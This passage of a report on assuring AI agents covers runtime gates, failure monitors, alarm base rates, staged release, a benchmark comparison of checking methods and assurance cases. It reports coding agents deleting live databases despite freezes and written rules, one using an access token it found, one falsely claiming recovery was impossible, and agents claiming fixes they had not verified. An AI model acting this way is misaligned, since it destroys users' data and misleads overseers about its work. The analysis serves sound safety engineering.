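2. The gate finds the rules that apply to this tool.
3. It reads the facts those rules need, here the contract's end date, from the company's records.
4. If a rule forbids the call, the gate refuses it and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise the tool carries it out.
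5. The log stores the proposed call and the gate's decision.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the action, start a different one, or tell a model to re-examine the plan. Stopping the action is the most dependable response, because re-examination leaves the decision to a model.

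In tests, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents and every hazardous action in ten categories of robot task. Each check added only milliseconds. The hazards in these benchmarks were already known, but a company has to identify them itself. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot tasks caught only 71% of the hazards, although about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous.

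### When the guarantee is exact

Huang expresses a gate's guarantee as a statement about every run. If g(s, a) = 1 means that the gate refuses action a in state s, then at every step

Exec(a) ⇒ g(s, a) = 0,

where Exec(a) means that the action takes place. The guarantee is exact if every relevant call passes through the gate and the state that the gate checked is the state when the call takes effect. It then holds however the model behaves, even if an attacker has hijacked it.

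A call can bypass the gate if the agent has another way to reach the tool, such as a password it finds in a file. The facts can also change between the check and the action. Suppose the gate confirms that a contract is still running two seconds before midnight, the contract expires at midnight, and the tool restores the line one second after midnight. Engineers can prevent this by making the database check the date and restore the line as one indivisible operation.

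Huang words the rule in two ways. In the first, once a record has shown that a line's contract has ended, the agent must never restore that line. A gate has to decide before the run is over, so in the second it refuses to restore a line if an earlier record in the run showed that the line's contract had ended. The two versions give the same result on every completed run. But both allow an agent that never opened the record to restore the line, so the gate described above reads the date itself.

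A gate can block an action but can't make the agent take a required one. Huang's example is a rule that the agent must run a diagnostic after every repair. If the agent does nothing after a repair, there is no tool call for the gate to refuse. The company could stop the agent from closing the conversation until it has run the diagnostic, but the agent might just leave the conversation open. Having ordinary software run the diagnostic after each repair would be more reliable, but this doesn't work for duties that require judgement, such as calling in staff when a customer seems confused.

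Huang's gates also refuse only tool calls, so they would not stop the agent from telling a customer that a broken line works.

### Written rules and missing permissions

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent and had declared a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and over 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent claimed that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data.

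The warnings were only text in the model's input, and the agent kept its access to the database throughout. SaaStr adds that the same database served both development and live use, and that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze. An instruction not to touch the live database may make a deletion less likely, but nobody can say by how much. An agent without permission to change that database can't delete it directly, whatever the model outputs.

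Replit has since separated the two databases and now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database and reads only a copy. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so this protection depends on a person reading the warning.

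Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a similar deletion on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent had trouble with a login while working in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and this deleted the live database.

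The agent had a written rule here too. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent as saying that the rule forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover databases.

Railway already had a safeguard against such mistakes. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The safeguard did not cover the agent's call, which went through Railway's API, where deletion was immediate. The agent used an access token it had found on the user's machine. That token covered everything in the account, although Railway also offered narrower ones.

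Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). A delay like this is useful alongside a gate because it also protects against mistakes nobody wrote a rule for.

Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, which backups only partly restored. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to mishandled Windows junctions, which are folders that lead to another location on the disk. A gate that checked only a folder's name could approve a deletion that removes files somewhere else.

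These cases show how little time people have to react when an agent fails. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alarm sent to staff would almost certainly have come too late. The cases don't give a failure rate, because there is no count of the agents that did similar work without an incident.

### How a monitor predicts failure

Monitors can look for problems that are hard to express as a rule. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on records of finished runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure. After every step, a program turns the agent's action and its result into a structured record. A small neural network then updates its estimate of the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate reaches a threshold.

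The researchers set the threshold using successful runs kept apart from the training data, aiming for false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. They tested the monitor on four benchmarks of web browsing, customer service and computer work. Its average recall, the share of failed runs that raised an alarm, ranged from 56.1% to 93.0% across the benchmarks.

A monitor can have high recall and still raise its alarms too late to be useful. Two older methods caught at least 81% of failed runs on three of the benchmarks, but usually just before the run ended. In one failed 20-step run, PrefixGuard raised its alarm at step 13. On some benchmarks, however, PrefixGuard caught fewer failures when it had to predict them further ahead.

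A monitor learns to detect only the failures marked in its training labels. Huang and colleagues also checked five rules about tool use in a retail benchmark and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. A monitor trained on those scores would learn to classify runs with such violations as successes.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs its agent 100,000 times and 100 of the runs are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

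| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 8.3% of the alarms are real, although the monitor is right about 99% of all runs. In general,

share of alarms that are real = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of runs that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. When π is small, false alarms outnumber real ones unless F is smaller still. In this example, F would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% before half of the alarms were real.

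The telecom company's staff would spend about 9 hours a day for ten days checking these 1,089 alarms, at five minutes each. At the 10% false-alarm rate PrefixGuard aims for, there would be about 10,000 alarms, which would take about 84 hours a day to check. Fewer than 1% of them would be real. PrefixGuard's alarms are more useful on its benchmarks, where failures are common (94 of the 359 retail runs failed).

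A second check on the flagged runs can reduce the staff's work. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, staff see about 181 alarms, of which 81 are real. But the number of harmful runs they never see rises from 10 to 19. This calculation assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, which is optimistic if both rely on similar models.

A monitor's recall is hard to measure in real use. The 10 missed runs are among 98,911 that raised no alarm, so staff who read 1,000 of those at random have about a 10% chance of finding one or more.

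### People who approve by habit

A reviewer who dismissed all 1,089 alarms without reading them would be right 92% of the time. Human approval has the same weakness, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves everything will rarely be wrong and will save a lot of time.

Pan and colleagues include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, among the conditions that influence whether technical failures cause harm, but they don't estimate how common it is. People can also investigate a real alarm and make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's on-call team did when it advised against stopping the ExploitGym run in June 2026, though that case doesn't show that automation bias was to blame.

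Nearly all the requests may deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. A company can get better evidence by planting harmful requests among the real ones. If reviewers refuse 12 of 20 planted requests, the best estimate is that they stop 60% of such requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. The planted requests have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

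Asking for approval less often probably also helps. Pan and colleagues recommend matching the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging to pausing the run, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the whole system. A company could then reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo and show the reviewer the facts relevant to each decision.

### Staged release and incident reports

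In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of customers and increases the share if the results are good. The phone company might start with 5% of its customers, or 500 conversations a day. If the new version harms one customer in 100, it would harm about 5 people a day instead of the 100 it would harm in a full release.

A staged release gathers evidence more slowly, however. The company needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure to bound the failure rate at 0.1%, which takes six days with 5% of its customers but about seven hours with all of them. A staged release also helps only if someone notices failures before the next stage. A wrong charge that customers discover on their monthly bill could easily go unnoticed for six days.

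Incident reporting is most useful when it leads to a repair. Pan and colleagues recommend a practice from reliability engineering in which staff record each failure, analyse its cause, correct it and check whether failures become rarer. Railway followed part of this cycle after the PocketOS deletion, and the change it made also protects its other customers.

Public databases let other companies learn from these failures. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit deletion, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) covers the later case. The OECD entry's AI-generated summary reports significant data loss, but Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. Early accounts can be incomplete, so readers need to look for later ones.

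### What to retest after a change

The table is a starting point for deciding in advance, as Mirto and colleagues suggest, how much to retest after each change.

| Change | What to retest | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Different or updated model | Tasks, rules, robustness and fairness; monitor error rates | Data checks; a gate's guarantee |
| Prompt or policy document | Affected tasks and rules, a sample of other tasks, fairness and prompt injection | Data checks; a gate's guarantee, if its rule is still the right one |
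| New tool or wider permission | Tasks that could involve it, tool failures, prompt injection, and routes around the gate | Checks on unrelated data |
| Documents or account records | Data checks, and tasks that use the changed facts | Results that don't depend on those facts |
| Different customers or requests | Comparison of test tasks with real requests; new tasks where they differ | A gate's guarantee |

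A gate's guarantee can still hold after a change of model because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The change is more likely to alter a monitor's error rates, because the new model may fail in ways that leave different traces in the log.

A company that rents its model may not know when the model has changed. It can ask the developer for a fixed version, or run the same small set of tasks every day and investigate if the results change. Pan and colleagues list errors on fixed tasks like these as one warning sign of drift.

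Repairs need retesting too. For instance, if the company adds a gate and it refuses an action, the agent may try a different tool or tell the customer that the action succeeded.

### Constructed example: the telecom agent goes live

The phone company releases its agent to 5% of customers for six days, or 3,000 conversations. Before the agent can restore a line, a gate checks the contract's recorded end date. The gate blocks one request, and the agent restores no line whose recorded end date has passed. However, staff found wrong end dates in the account records, and these can cause the gate to make wrong decisions too.

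A monitor for false reassurance raises 70 alarms, and staff confirm 21 of them. They also read 200 of the other 2,930 conversations and find one more case, which suggests about 15 missed cases in all. The monitor's estimated recall is therefore 21 out of 36, or 58%, though the estimate of missed cases is based on a single conversation.

Staff must also approve every top-up during the trial, and they approve all 600. Their screen shows the customer's request and the price but not how much data the customer has left, and 210 of these customers have more than 1 GB. These sales don't break the written policy, and the monitor doesn't flag them because it checks only for false reassurance. The company then releases the agent to everyone and stops requiring approval for top-ups. With 2,000 top-up requests a day, the agent now makes about 700 sales daily to customers who have more than 1 GB left.

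## What several methods find on the same runs

When a company tests, monitors and gates its agent, some of these methods may find failures that the others miss, and some may mostly repeat each other. The most direct way to find out is to apply them all to the same runs. Huang did this with 456 recorded conversations from the telecom part of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer service benchmark τ-bench.

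The agent in these runs was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and GPT-4.1 played the customers. The agent attempted each of the 114 tasks four times. Huang started with the benchmark's outcome check, then added a rule check, a check of the agent's actions against its own evidence, and a monitor. Finally, Huang replayed the recorded tool calls through a gate.

| Method added | Runs it flags | New runs | Total flagged |
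|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 231 | 231 | 231 |
| Rule check | 338 | 160 | 391 |
| Evidence check | 117 | 10 | 401 |
| Monitor | 183 | 6 | 407 |
| Gate | 30 | 0 | 407 |

The number of new runs each method adds depends on the order in which the methods are applied. If the monitor had come before the evidence check, it would have added 11 runs and the evidence check 5. Huang therefore also counts the runs that only one method flags: 95 for the rule check, 7 for the outcome check, 6 for the monitor and 5 for the evidence check. In one of the 7 runs that only the outcome check flags, the agent worked for 49 steps without breaking a rule but never fixed the fault.

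### A restored line

In one run, the agent looked up a suspended line and read that its contract had ended on 31 January 2025. After the customer paid an overdue bill, the agent restored the line at step 28 even though the contract had ended. It then transferred the customer to staff. The outcome check passed the run because it required only the transfer.

The agent was not allowed to restore a line after reading that its contract had ended. This rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30 of them, including this one. The rule check flagged all 30, but the outcome check had passed 22 of them.

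Huang took twenty rules from the policy and the troubleshooting guide, and a human audit led to fixes to two of them. The totals leave out a rule that forbids text and a tool call in the same message. The agent broke that rule in 452 runs, so including it would have flagged almost every run. The total of 407 therefore partly reflects a decision about which rules matter.

Most of the other breaches are also fairly mild. The agent broke the remaining nineteen rules 540 times, counting each rule at most once per run. In 502 of these cases it broke a rule about troubleshooting steps, for example by not confirming that a SIM card worked after the customer reinserted it. For 307 of the 540, the rule check used the benchmark's record of the fault, which the agent never saw. A phone company would worry much more about the 30 restorations than about most of these 540 breaches.

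Even so, 160 of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check broke at least one of the nineteen rules. Other parts of the benchmark show a similar pattern. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studied runs that reach the right result although the agent skipped a required check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) measured how often this happened with a standard agent. In runs that passed, the agent made 25.4% of its changes to airline records and 47.6% of its changes to retail records without first doing a lookup that the rules required.

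### A top-up against the agent's own evidence

In another run, a customer had no mobile data connection. The agent read that she had used 8.7 GB of her 15 GB and told her she hadn't reached her limit. After several failed repairs, it read the same figure again, told her she had plenty left, and sold her another 1 GB for $2. The sale broke no rule because the agent had checked her usage and the price, and 1 GB was a permitted amount. The run failed the outcome check, but the score doesn't show that the agent made a needless sale.

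An evidence check looks for such decisions. In the full version, a program called an interpreter reads the conversation and builds a map of the agent's reasons. It records which facts the agent has observed, which statements contradict each other, and what each action rests on. When a new fact undermines an old one, the old fact loses its standing, and so does everything that rests on it. An action a is grounded if its reason and everything beneath that reason still stand:

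grounded(a) ⇔ x ∈ St for every x in the support of a,

where St is the set of statements in good standing and the support of a contains its immediate reason and everything that reason rests on. An action with no reason is not grounded. The top-up rested on the claim that the customer's data had run out, which two readings contradicted, so it fails the test.

The map describes what the conversation supports, but the model may have had some other reason for its action. The map also depends on the interpreter's accuracy, since a missing link could make a baseless action look grounded. Huang replaced the interpreter with two fixed tests to avoid this problem. Before the agent claims to have fixed a fault, its own diagnostic must have come back healthy after its last change. Before it sells a top-up, it must have read that the customer's data has run out.

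The two tests flagged 117 runs, 112 for an unsupported claim that the fault was fixed and 5 for an unsupported top-up. The agent lacked support for 123 of its 181 claims of success, but 71 of the 117 runs passed the outcome check, so many of the claims may have been true. Even when the agent guesses correctly, the customer has no good reason to believe it. The check can also pass an action that breaks a rule, as in one run where the agent had the facts it needed but restored an expired line.

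Newer models still act on incomplete evidence. For *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) invented 656 cases in which an agent must establish certain facts before it acts. In the group of cases that required a single action, such as a refund, Claude Opus 5 acted too early in 38.8% of the runs in which it acted, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 45.8%, each working in its developer's own coding tool. When they waited until they had the evidence, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 97.2%.

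In a separate test, both models judged whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action, and were right more than 96% of the time. They could judge evidence well when someone gave it to them, but often failed to collect it. These rates depend on how much evidence the researchers required, which the agents weren't told, so the rates aren't comparable with Huang's. They do suggest that newer models have this weakness too.

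### A long run and an early alarm

In the next run, a customer couldn't send picture messages because of a fault with six causes. Over 107 steps, the agent took no unsupported actions, but it never solved the problem. The outcome check could detect this failure only at the end, while the monitor's risk score crossed its alarm threshold at step 4.

Very little can have gone wrong by step 4, so the monitor probably detected a difficult kind of problem rather than the agent's later drift. This would still help a company that wants to send hard cases to staff early.

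Huang's monitor is a simple statistical classifier that scores a run from the events so far and the latest six steps. Huang trained it on runs labelled with the outcome check's verdict and set its threshold to allow false alarms on at most 10% of the runs that passed. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that failed the outcome check and 22 of the 225 that passed. The six runs that it added to the total, raising it from 401 to 407, are among those 22. All six are false alarms according to the training labels, so they are weak evidence that the monitor found anything new.

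The monitor caught none of the 30 forbidden restorations, largely because its labels marked 22 of those runs as successes. The remaining 8 had failed the outcome check, but they probably looked much like the other 22. When Huang retrained the monitor on whether a run broke this rule, it caught 22 of the 30 but also raised 42 false alarms. A second set of runs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, contained 22 forbidden restorations. The monitor trained on outcomes caught none, and the one trained on this rule caught 20.

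A better monitor of outcomes would not solve this problem. If V is the event that a run breaks a rule and F is the event that it fails the outcome check, then

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(V and not F).

Suppose a company shows that at most 2% of runs fail the outcome check and that at most 1% pass it while breaking a rule. Then at most 3% of runs break a rule. The first figure alone gives no useful limit on rule-breaking, because an agent could pass the outcome check on every run and still break a rule each time.

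### When two methods miss the same failures

Suppose two methods each miss 10% of failures. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses).

If methods A and B each miss 10% of problems and their misses are unrelated, 1% of problems (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If B misses everything that A misses, 10% get past both, so using B as well as A catches nothing more.

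Methods can miss the same failures even if they share no data or code, because some failures are hard for any method to detect. Suppose 90% of failures are ordinary and each method misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each method misses 82% of those. Each method still misses 10% overall (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%). Even if their misses are unrelated within each kind of failure, together they miss

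0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%,

which is nearly seven times the figure for independent methods.

Safety engineers have long faced the same problem with programs that separate teams write as backups for each other. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, wrote that claims that such programs fail independently "are not believable". Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, and Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, studied arguments in which several lines of evidence, or legs, support one safety claim. Huang cites both for the point that different kinds of evidence may not support a claim independently.

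A shared assumption limits how much a second leg can help. Suppose each leg has its own 10% chance of being misleading, and there is also a 5% chance that both rest on a wrong reading of the policy. The chance that both mislead is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. If more legs are added that use the same reading, the chance that all of them mislead still cannot fall below 5%.

Huang compares the number of runs that two methods both flagged with the number expected if their flags were unrelated. For the monitor and the outcome check, the expected number is 456 × (183/456) × (231/456), or about 93.

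| Pair | Runs flagged by both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check and outcome check | 178 | 171 |
| Rule check and evidence check | 102 | 87 |
| Evidence check and outcome check | 46 | 59 |
| Monitor and outcome check | 161 | 93 |

The monitor flags mostly the same runs as the outcome check, as expected from its training, so a company shouldn't count their agreement as confirmation. The other pairs of methods flag the same runs about as often as unrelated methods would. This is encouraging but doesn't show that their misses are unrelated, because nobody established which runs had actually failed.

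Huang also had a second program written from the same rules, and its verdicts matched the first program's on all 9,120 combinations of rule and run, which makes a coding error unlikely. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a second implementation revealed such an error, in which the original program had paired some actions in τ-bench runs with the results of unrelated actions. But two programs that use the same reading of a rule will share any mistake in that reading. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a later version of the benchmark permits a workaround in one airline task but not in another, although the same policy clause covers both.

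### The ledger

Huang combines the evidence in a ledger. Each entry names a requirement, the deployment it concerns, and the kind of result that would satisfy it, such as an exact guarantee or a test set without breaches. It then has one of three statuses:

- Established: the evidence is of the required kind, concerns the right deployment, and rests on supported assumptions.
- Addressed but not established: at least one method can check the requirement, but the result is missing, too weak or unfavourable.
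- Unaddressed: no available method can check it.

The table gives the main entries. A test set satisfies a rule here if the rule applied at least once and the agent never broke it.

| Requirement | Deployment | Result needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rules, including reading a bill before requesting payment | Without gate | Clean test set | Established for this test set |
| The other thirteen rules | Without gate | Clean test set | Addressed but not established: the agent broke each one |
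| No restoration after a record shows an ended contract | With gate | Exact | Established, if every call passes through the gate and the gate keeps the record |
| The other nineteen rules | With gate | Clean test set | Addressed but not established: no runs |
| A limit on the chance of breaking any rule | Either | Bound on risk | Unaddressed |
| No restoration when the contract has really ended | Either | Exact | Unaddressed: no method reads the true state |

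Separating addressed requirements from unaddressed ones helps a company decide what to do next. An addressed requirement may need more runs or a repair to the agent, but more runs of the same tests can't help with an unaddressed one. If the list of requirements is fixed, adding a method may reduce the number left unaddressed and can't increase it.

Finding no breaches in testing can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The agent never broke the rule allowing only one tool call per message, which applied in all 456 runs. Counting the 114 tasks, rather than the runs, as the independent units gives a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the rule's breach rate.

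When a company wants a claim about several rules together, the bounds for the separate rules add up. With twenty rules and a bound of 1% on each, the chance of breaking at least one could be as high as 20%. The chances that the bounds are wrong also add up. If each bound has 95% confidence, the twenty 5% chances of error sum to 100%, so this method guarantees no confidence in the combined claim. Getting 95% confidence overall would take 99.75% confidence in each bound, which requires about 600 clean independent runs per rule instead of 300.

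### Why the gate needs new runs

The gate refused all 30 forbidden restorations in the replay, but the recorded conversations contain no refusals, so they can't show how the agent would respond to one. In the run with the ended contract, for example, everything after step 28 happened because the restoration succeeded. The gated agent is a separate deployment, and the ledger doesn't apply the other results to it.

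Experiments with live gates support this caution. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added a rule-based gate to the airline part of τ²-bench. The agent's success rate rose by 15 percentage points, and the share of runs in which it wrongly changed the database fell by 19 points. The gate refused 33 calls in 24 of 100 runs. After these refusals, the agent often seems to have found an acceptable way to continue.

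Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found no significant benefit from gates on the same benchmark's airline and retail tasks. In these gates, a language model read a shortened version of the conversation and judged each proposed change. In one retail run, the shortened version left out an order's status, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times and the gate ended the run. Huang's gate applies a fixed rule rather than a model's judgement.

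Strict gates can also prevent useful work. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared sets of rules of increasing strictness in 225 controlled runs with planted faults and misuse. The strictest set raised the share of violations prevented from 0% to 68% but cut task success from 36% to 7%. A company that knows only how its agent performed without the gate can't predict either effect.

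### The runs that nothing flagged

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs. If the four methods' flags had been unrelated, about 26 runs would have gone unflagged. The larger number could mean that the methods miss the same problems, or that many of the 49 runs were fine. Only an independent audit could distinguish these explanations, and Huang doesn't report one.

Some failures could escape every check on the list. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass each check but break the policy as a whole. One category involves cumulative sums, such as several payments that are each below a limit but together exceed it.

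The study also covers only one old model and one domain, and it uses simple stand-ins for the published versions of the methods. A model, rather than people, audited the two tests of the agent's evidence. The preprint has a single author, who also helped to develop several of the methods it organises. These limits make the totals a poor guide to how much each method would add for another agent. They don't undermine the example of the restored line, which anyone can check in the released logs.

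### Comparing methods with people's judgement

Im's study includes the human verdicts that Huang's lacks. It scored 2,160 airline and retail runs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Im and a colleague then separately read 120 of them without seeing any automatic verdict, and afterwards resolved their disagreements. They found 11 runs in which the agent changed the database when the policy required no change.

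One automatic method used no language model. It checked only whether the agent had changed the database when the task called for a change and left it unchanged otherwise. The table compares this method with the benchmark's outcome check and with language model judges.

| Method | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge, without the policy | 10 | 1 |
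| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check for a change | 0 | 2 |
| Outcome check | 0 | 9 |

Im's outcome check caught every forbidden change here because it compared the final database with the correct one. Huang's telecom runs used a different check, which passed 22 of 30 forbidden restorations. In the run with the ended contract, that check required only a handover.

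The simple check did well partly because someone had specified in advance whether each request called for a change, which is easy in a benchmark but harder with real customers. It also can't verify that a change was the right one. The human reviewers found 53 runs in which the agent's decision to change or not change the data was wrong, and the simple check caught only 24 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, though it missed more of the forbidden changes. The two might work well together, but Im didn't test a combination.

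Asking the same judge twice gave almost no new information. Across all the runs, GPT-4.1 mini repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the outcome check in only 56.2% of runs. A company that saw only the first figure might think the judge was reliable. Giving this judge the policy document hardly changed which forbidden changes it missed.

None of the methods was good at judging whether a run complied with the policy as a whole. Calling every run compliant would have matched the human verdict about 69% of the time, and no automatic method did better. The two people also found this hard, agreeing on 65% of the runs at first and 74% after discussing the criteria. Im's reviewers came from the same company, and there were only 11 forbidden changes, so the methods could rank differently on other runs. Outcome checks can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes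 a τ²-bench run that was marked as failed because the answer had to contain the number 1628, although the agent had correctly calculated a total of $708.

### Constructed example: a ledger for the telecom agent

The phone company makes a ledger for its gated agent from the results it already has.

| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never restore a line whose recorded contract has ended | Established | The gate checks every request |
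| Never restore a line whose contract has really ended | Addressed but not established | Some account records contain wrong dates |
| Never claim to have fixed a fault that persists | Addressed but not established | Staff found 22 cases in the trial |
| Never disclose an account to the wrong person | Addressed but not established | An outside tester succeeded |
| Offer repairs equally to fluent and less fluent writers | Addressed but not established | The company has not yet run its retest |

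The table has no row for needless sales. A manager then reads 100 trial conversations that no method flagged and finds 7 in which a customer with more than 1 GB of data left bought a top-up. Staff write an evidence check that flags a top-up if the agent's latest usage reading shows more than 1 GB left. It flags 210 of the 600 top-ups in the trial.

Some of those customers may have wanted extra data for a trip, so the company doesn't ban such sales. It adds a rule that the agent must tell customers how much data they have left and ask whether they still want to buy more. This changes the policy document and creates a new deployment, and the company has no runs yet showing that the agent follows the rule.

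## Assurance cases and deployment frameworks

The phone company's ledger shows which requirements have enough evidence, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may run. An assurance case sets out the argument for that decision. Laws, standards and government frameworks specify what evidence companies should gather for it, but few identify a result that would rule out deployment.

### The parts of an assurance case

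Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Other assurance cases have the same parts:

- The top claim is what the company wants to establish, including where and how it will use the agent.
- Sub-claims are narrower claims that should together establish the top claim.
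- Evidence, such as test results and logs, supports each sub-claim.
- Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on without proving them.
- Recorded doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters, are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong.

The step from the sub-claims to the top claim is easy to overlook. If the top claim is false, either at least one sub-claim is false or the sub-claims are all true but leave something out. For n sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ, therefore,

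P(top claim false) ≤ P(S₁ false) + … + P(Sₙ false) + P(all sub-claims true but top claim false).

With six sub-claims and a 2% doubt about each, the first six terms add up to 12%. More testing can reduce these terms but not the last one, which is the doubt about the premise of completeness.

The table is a short assurance case for the constructed telecom agent, including its new rule about telling customers how much data they have left. The top claim is that the agent can handle the company's 10,000 daily conversations without unacceptable harm to customers.

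| Method | Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and rule tests | It solves customers' problems and follows the policy | It passed 279 of 300 tasks | The company has no runs with the new rule |
| Data validation | Its records are accurate | 494 of 500 contract dates were right | Two of the errors hid an ended contract |
| Robustness tests | It withstands faults and attacks | 60 planted instructions failed | An outside tester succeeded on the second day |
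| Fairness tests | It offers repairs equally | Names had no clear effect | Less fluent writers got fewer repairs, and the retest is still to come |
| Explanations | Staff have found and fixed the cause of false reassurance | A note on the account page cut it from 31 runs in 40 to 6 | The evidence covers only five tasks |
| Runtime checks | They stop or catch what the tests missed | The gate blocked a forbidden restoration | The monitor misses about 42% of false reassurance |
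| **Step to the top claim** | If all six sub-claims hold, the agent is fit for use | **None** | Needless sales were on nobody's list until a manager read the conversations |

The case also assumes that every tool call passes through the gate and that the developer has not changed the rented model. Written this honestly, the case supports delaying the release, but the company could make release look much better justified by deleting the right-hand column.

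A real case can be far longer. Anthropic sketched some for its own future models in 2024 and expected a full one to run to hundreds of pages. It wanted the argument to be clear and checkable, and ideally to end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it did not say how low that probability should be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) addresses developers of the most capable models and leaves out companies that build products on them, so the phone company would have to adapt the method on its own.

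### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and recommended looking instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In 2006, shortly after the manufacturer completed the case, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that people had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. The manufacturer had left many hazards open or unclassified but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished.

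Selective reporting can greatly weaken the evidence in an assurance case even if nobody lies. Suppose an agent is unfit for use, and each of ten tests has an independent 50% chance of missing the problem. The chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If the company includes only its best result, a reader will see a clean test almost every time, whether or not the agent is fit. The case therefore needs to list every test the company ran, including those it abandoned.

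One response to the criticism is independent challenge, in which people who gain nothing from the release try to find flaws in the argument. OpenAI has proposed a version of this for training its own models. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, its guidelines include written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and work out why. A research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each review the case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any one of them could veto the training run.

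All three reviewers work for the company, however, so they may share its blind spots and its deadlines. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) reports that two employees told executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing, and that the executives ignored them to meet release deadlines, months before the attack on Hugging Face. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities, has resigned and says that the company is not taking enough care as it moves from one launch to the next (CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds models back when it needs to. It has also brought in outside evaluators, and Apollo Research is due to examine four specific claims about whether its models subvert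 their developers' intentions (thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Outside review can also fail. Haddon-Cave found that the firm acting as independent adviser on Nimrod's safety case had not done its job properly.

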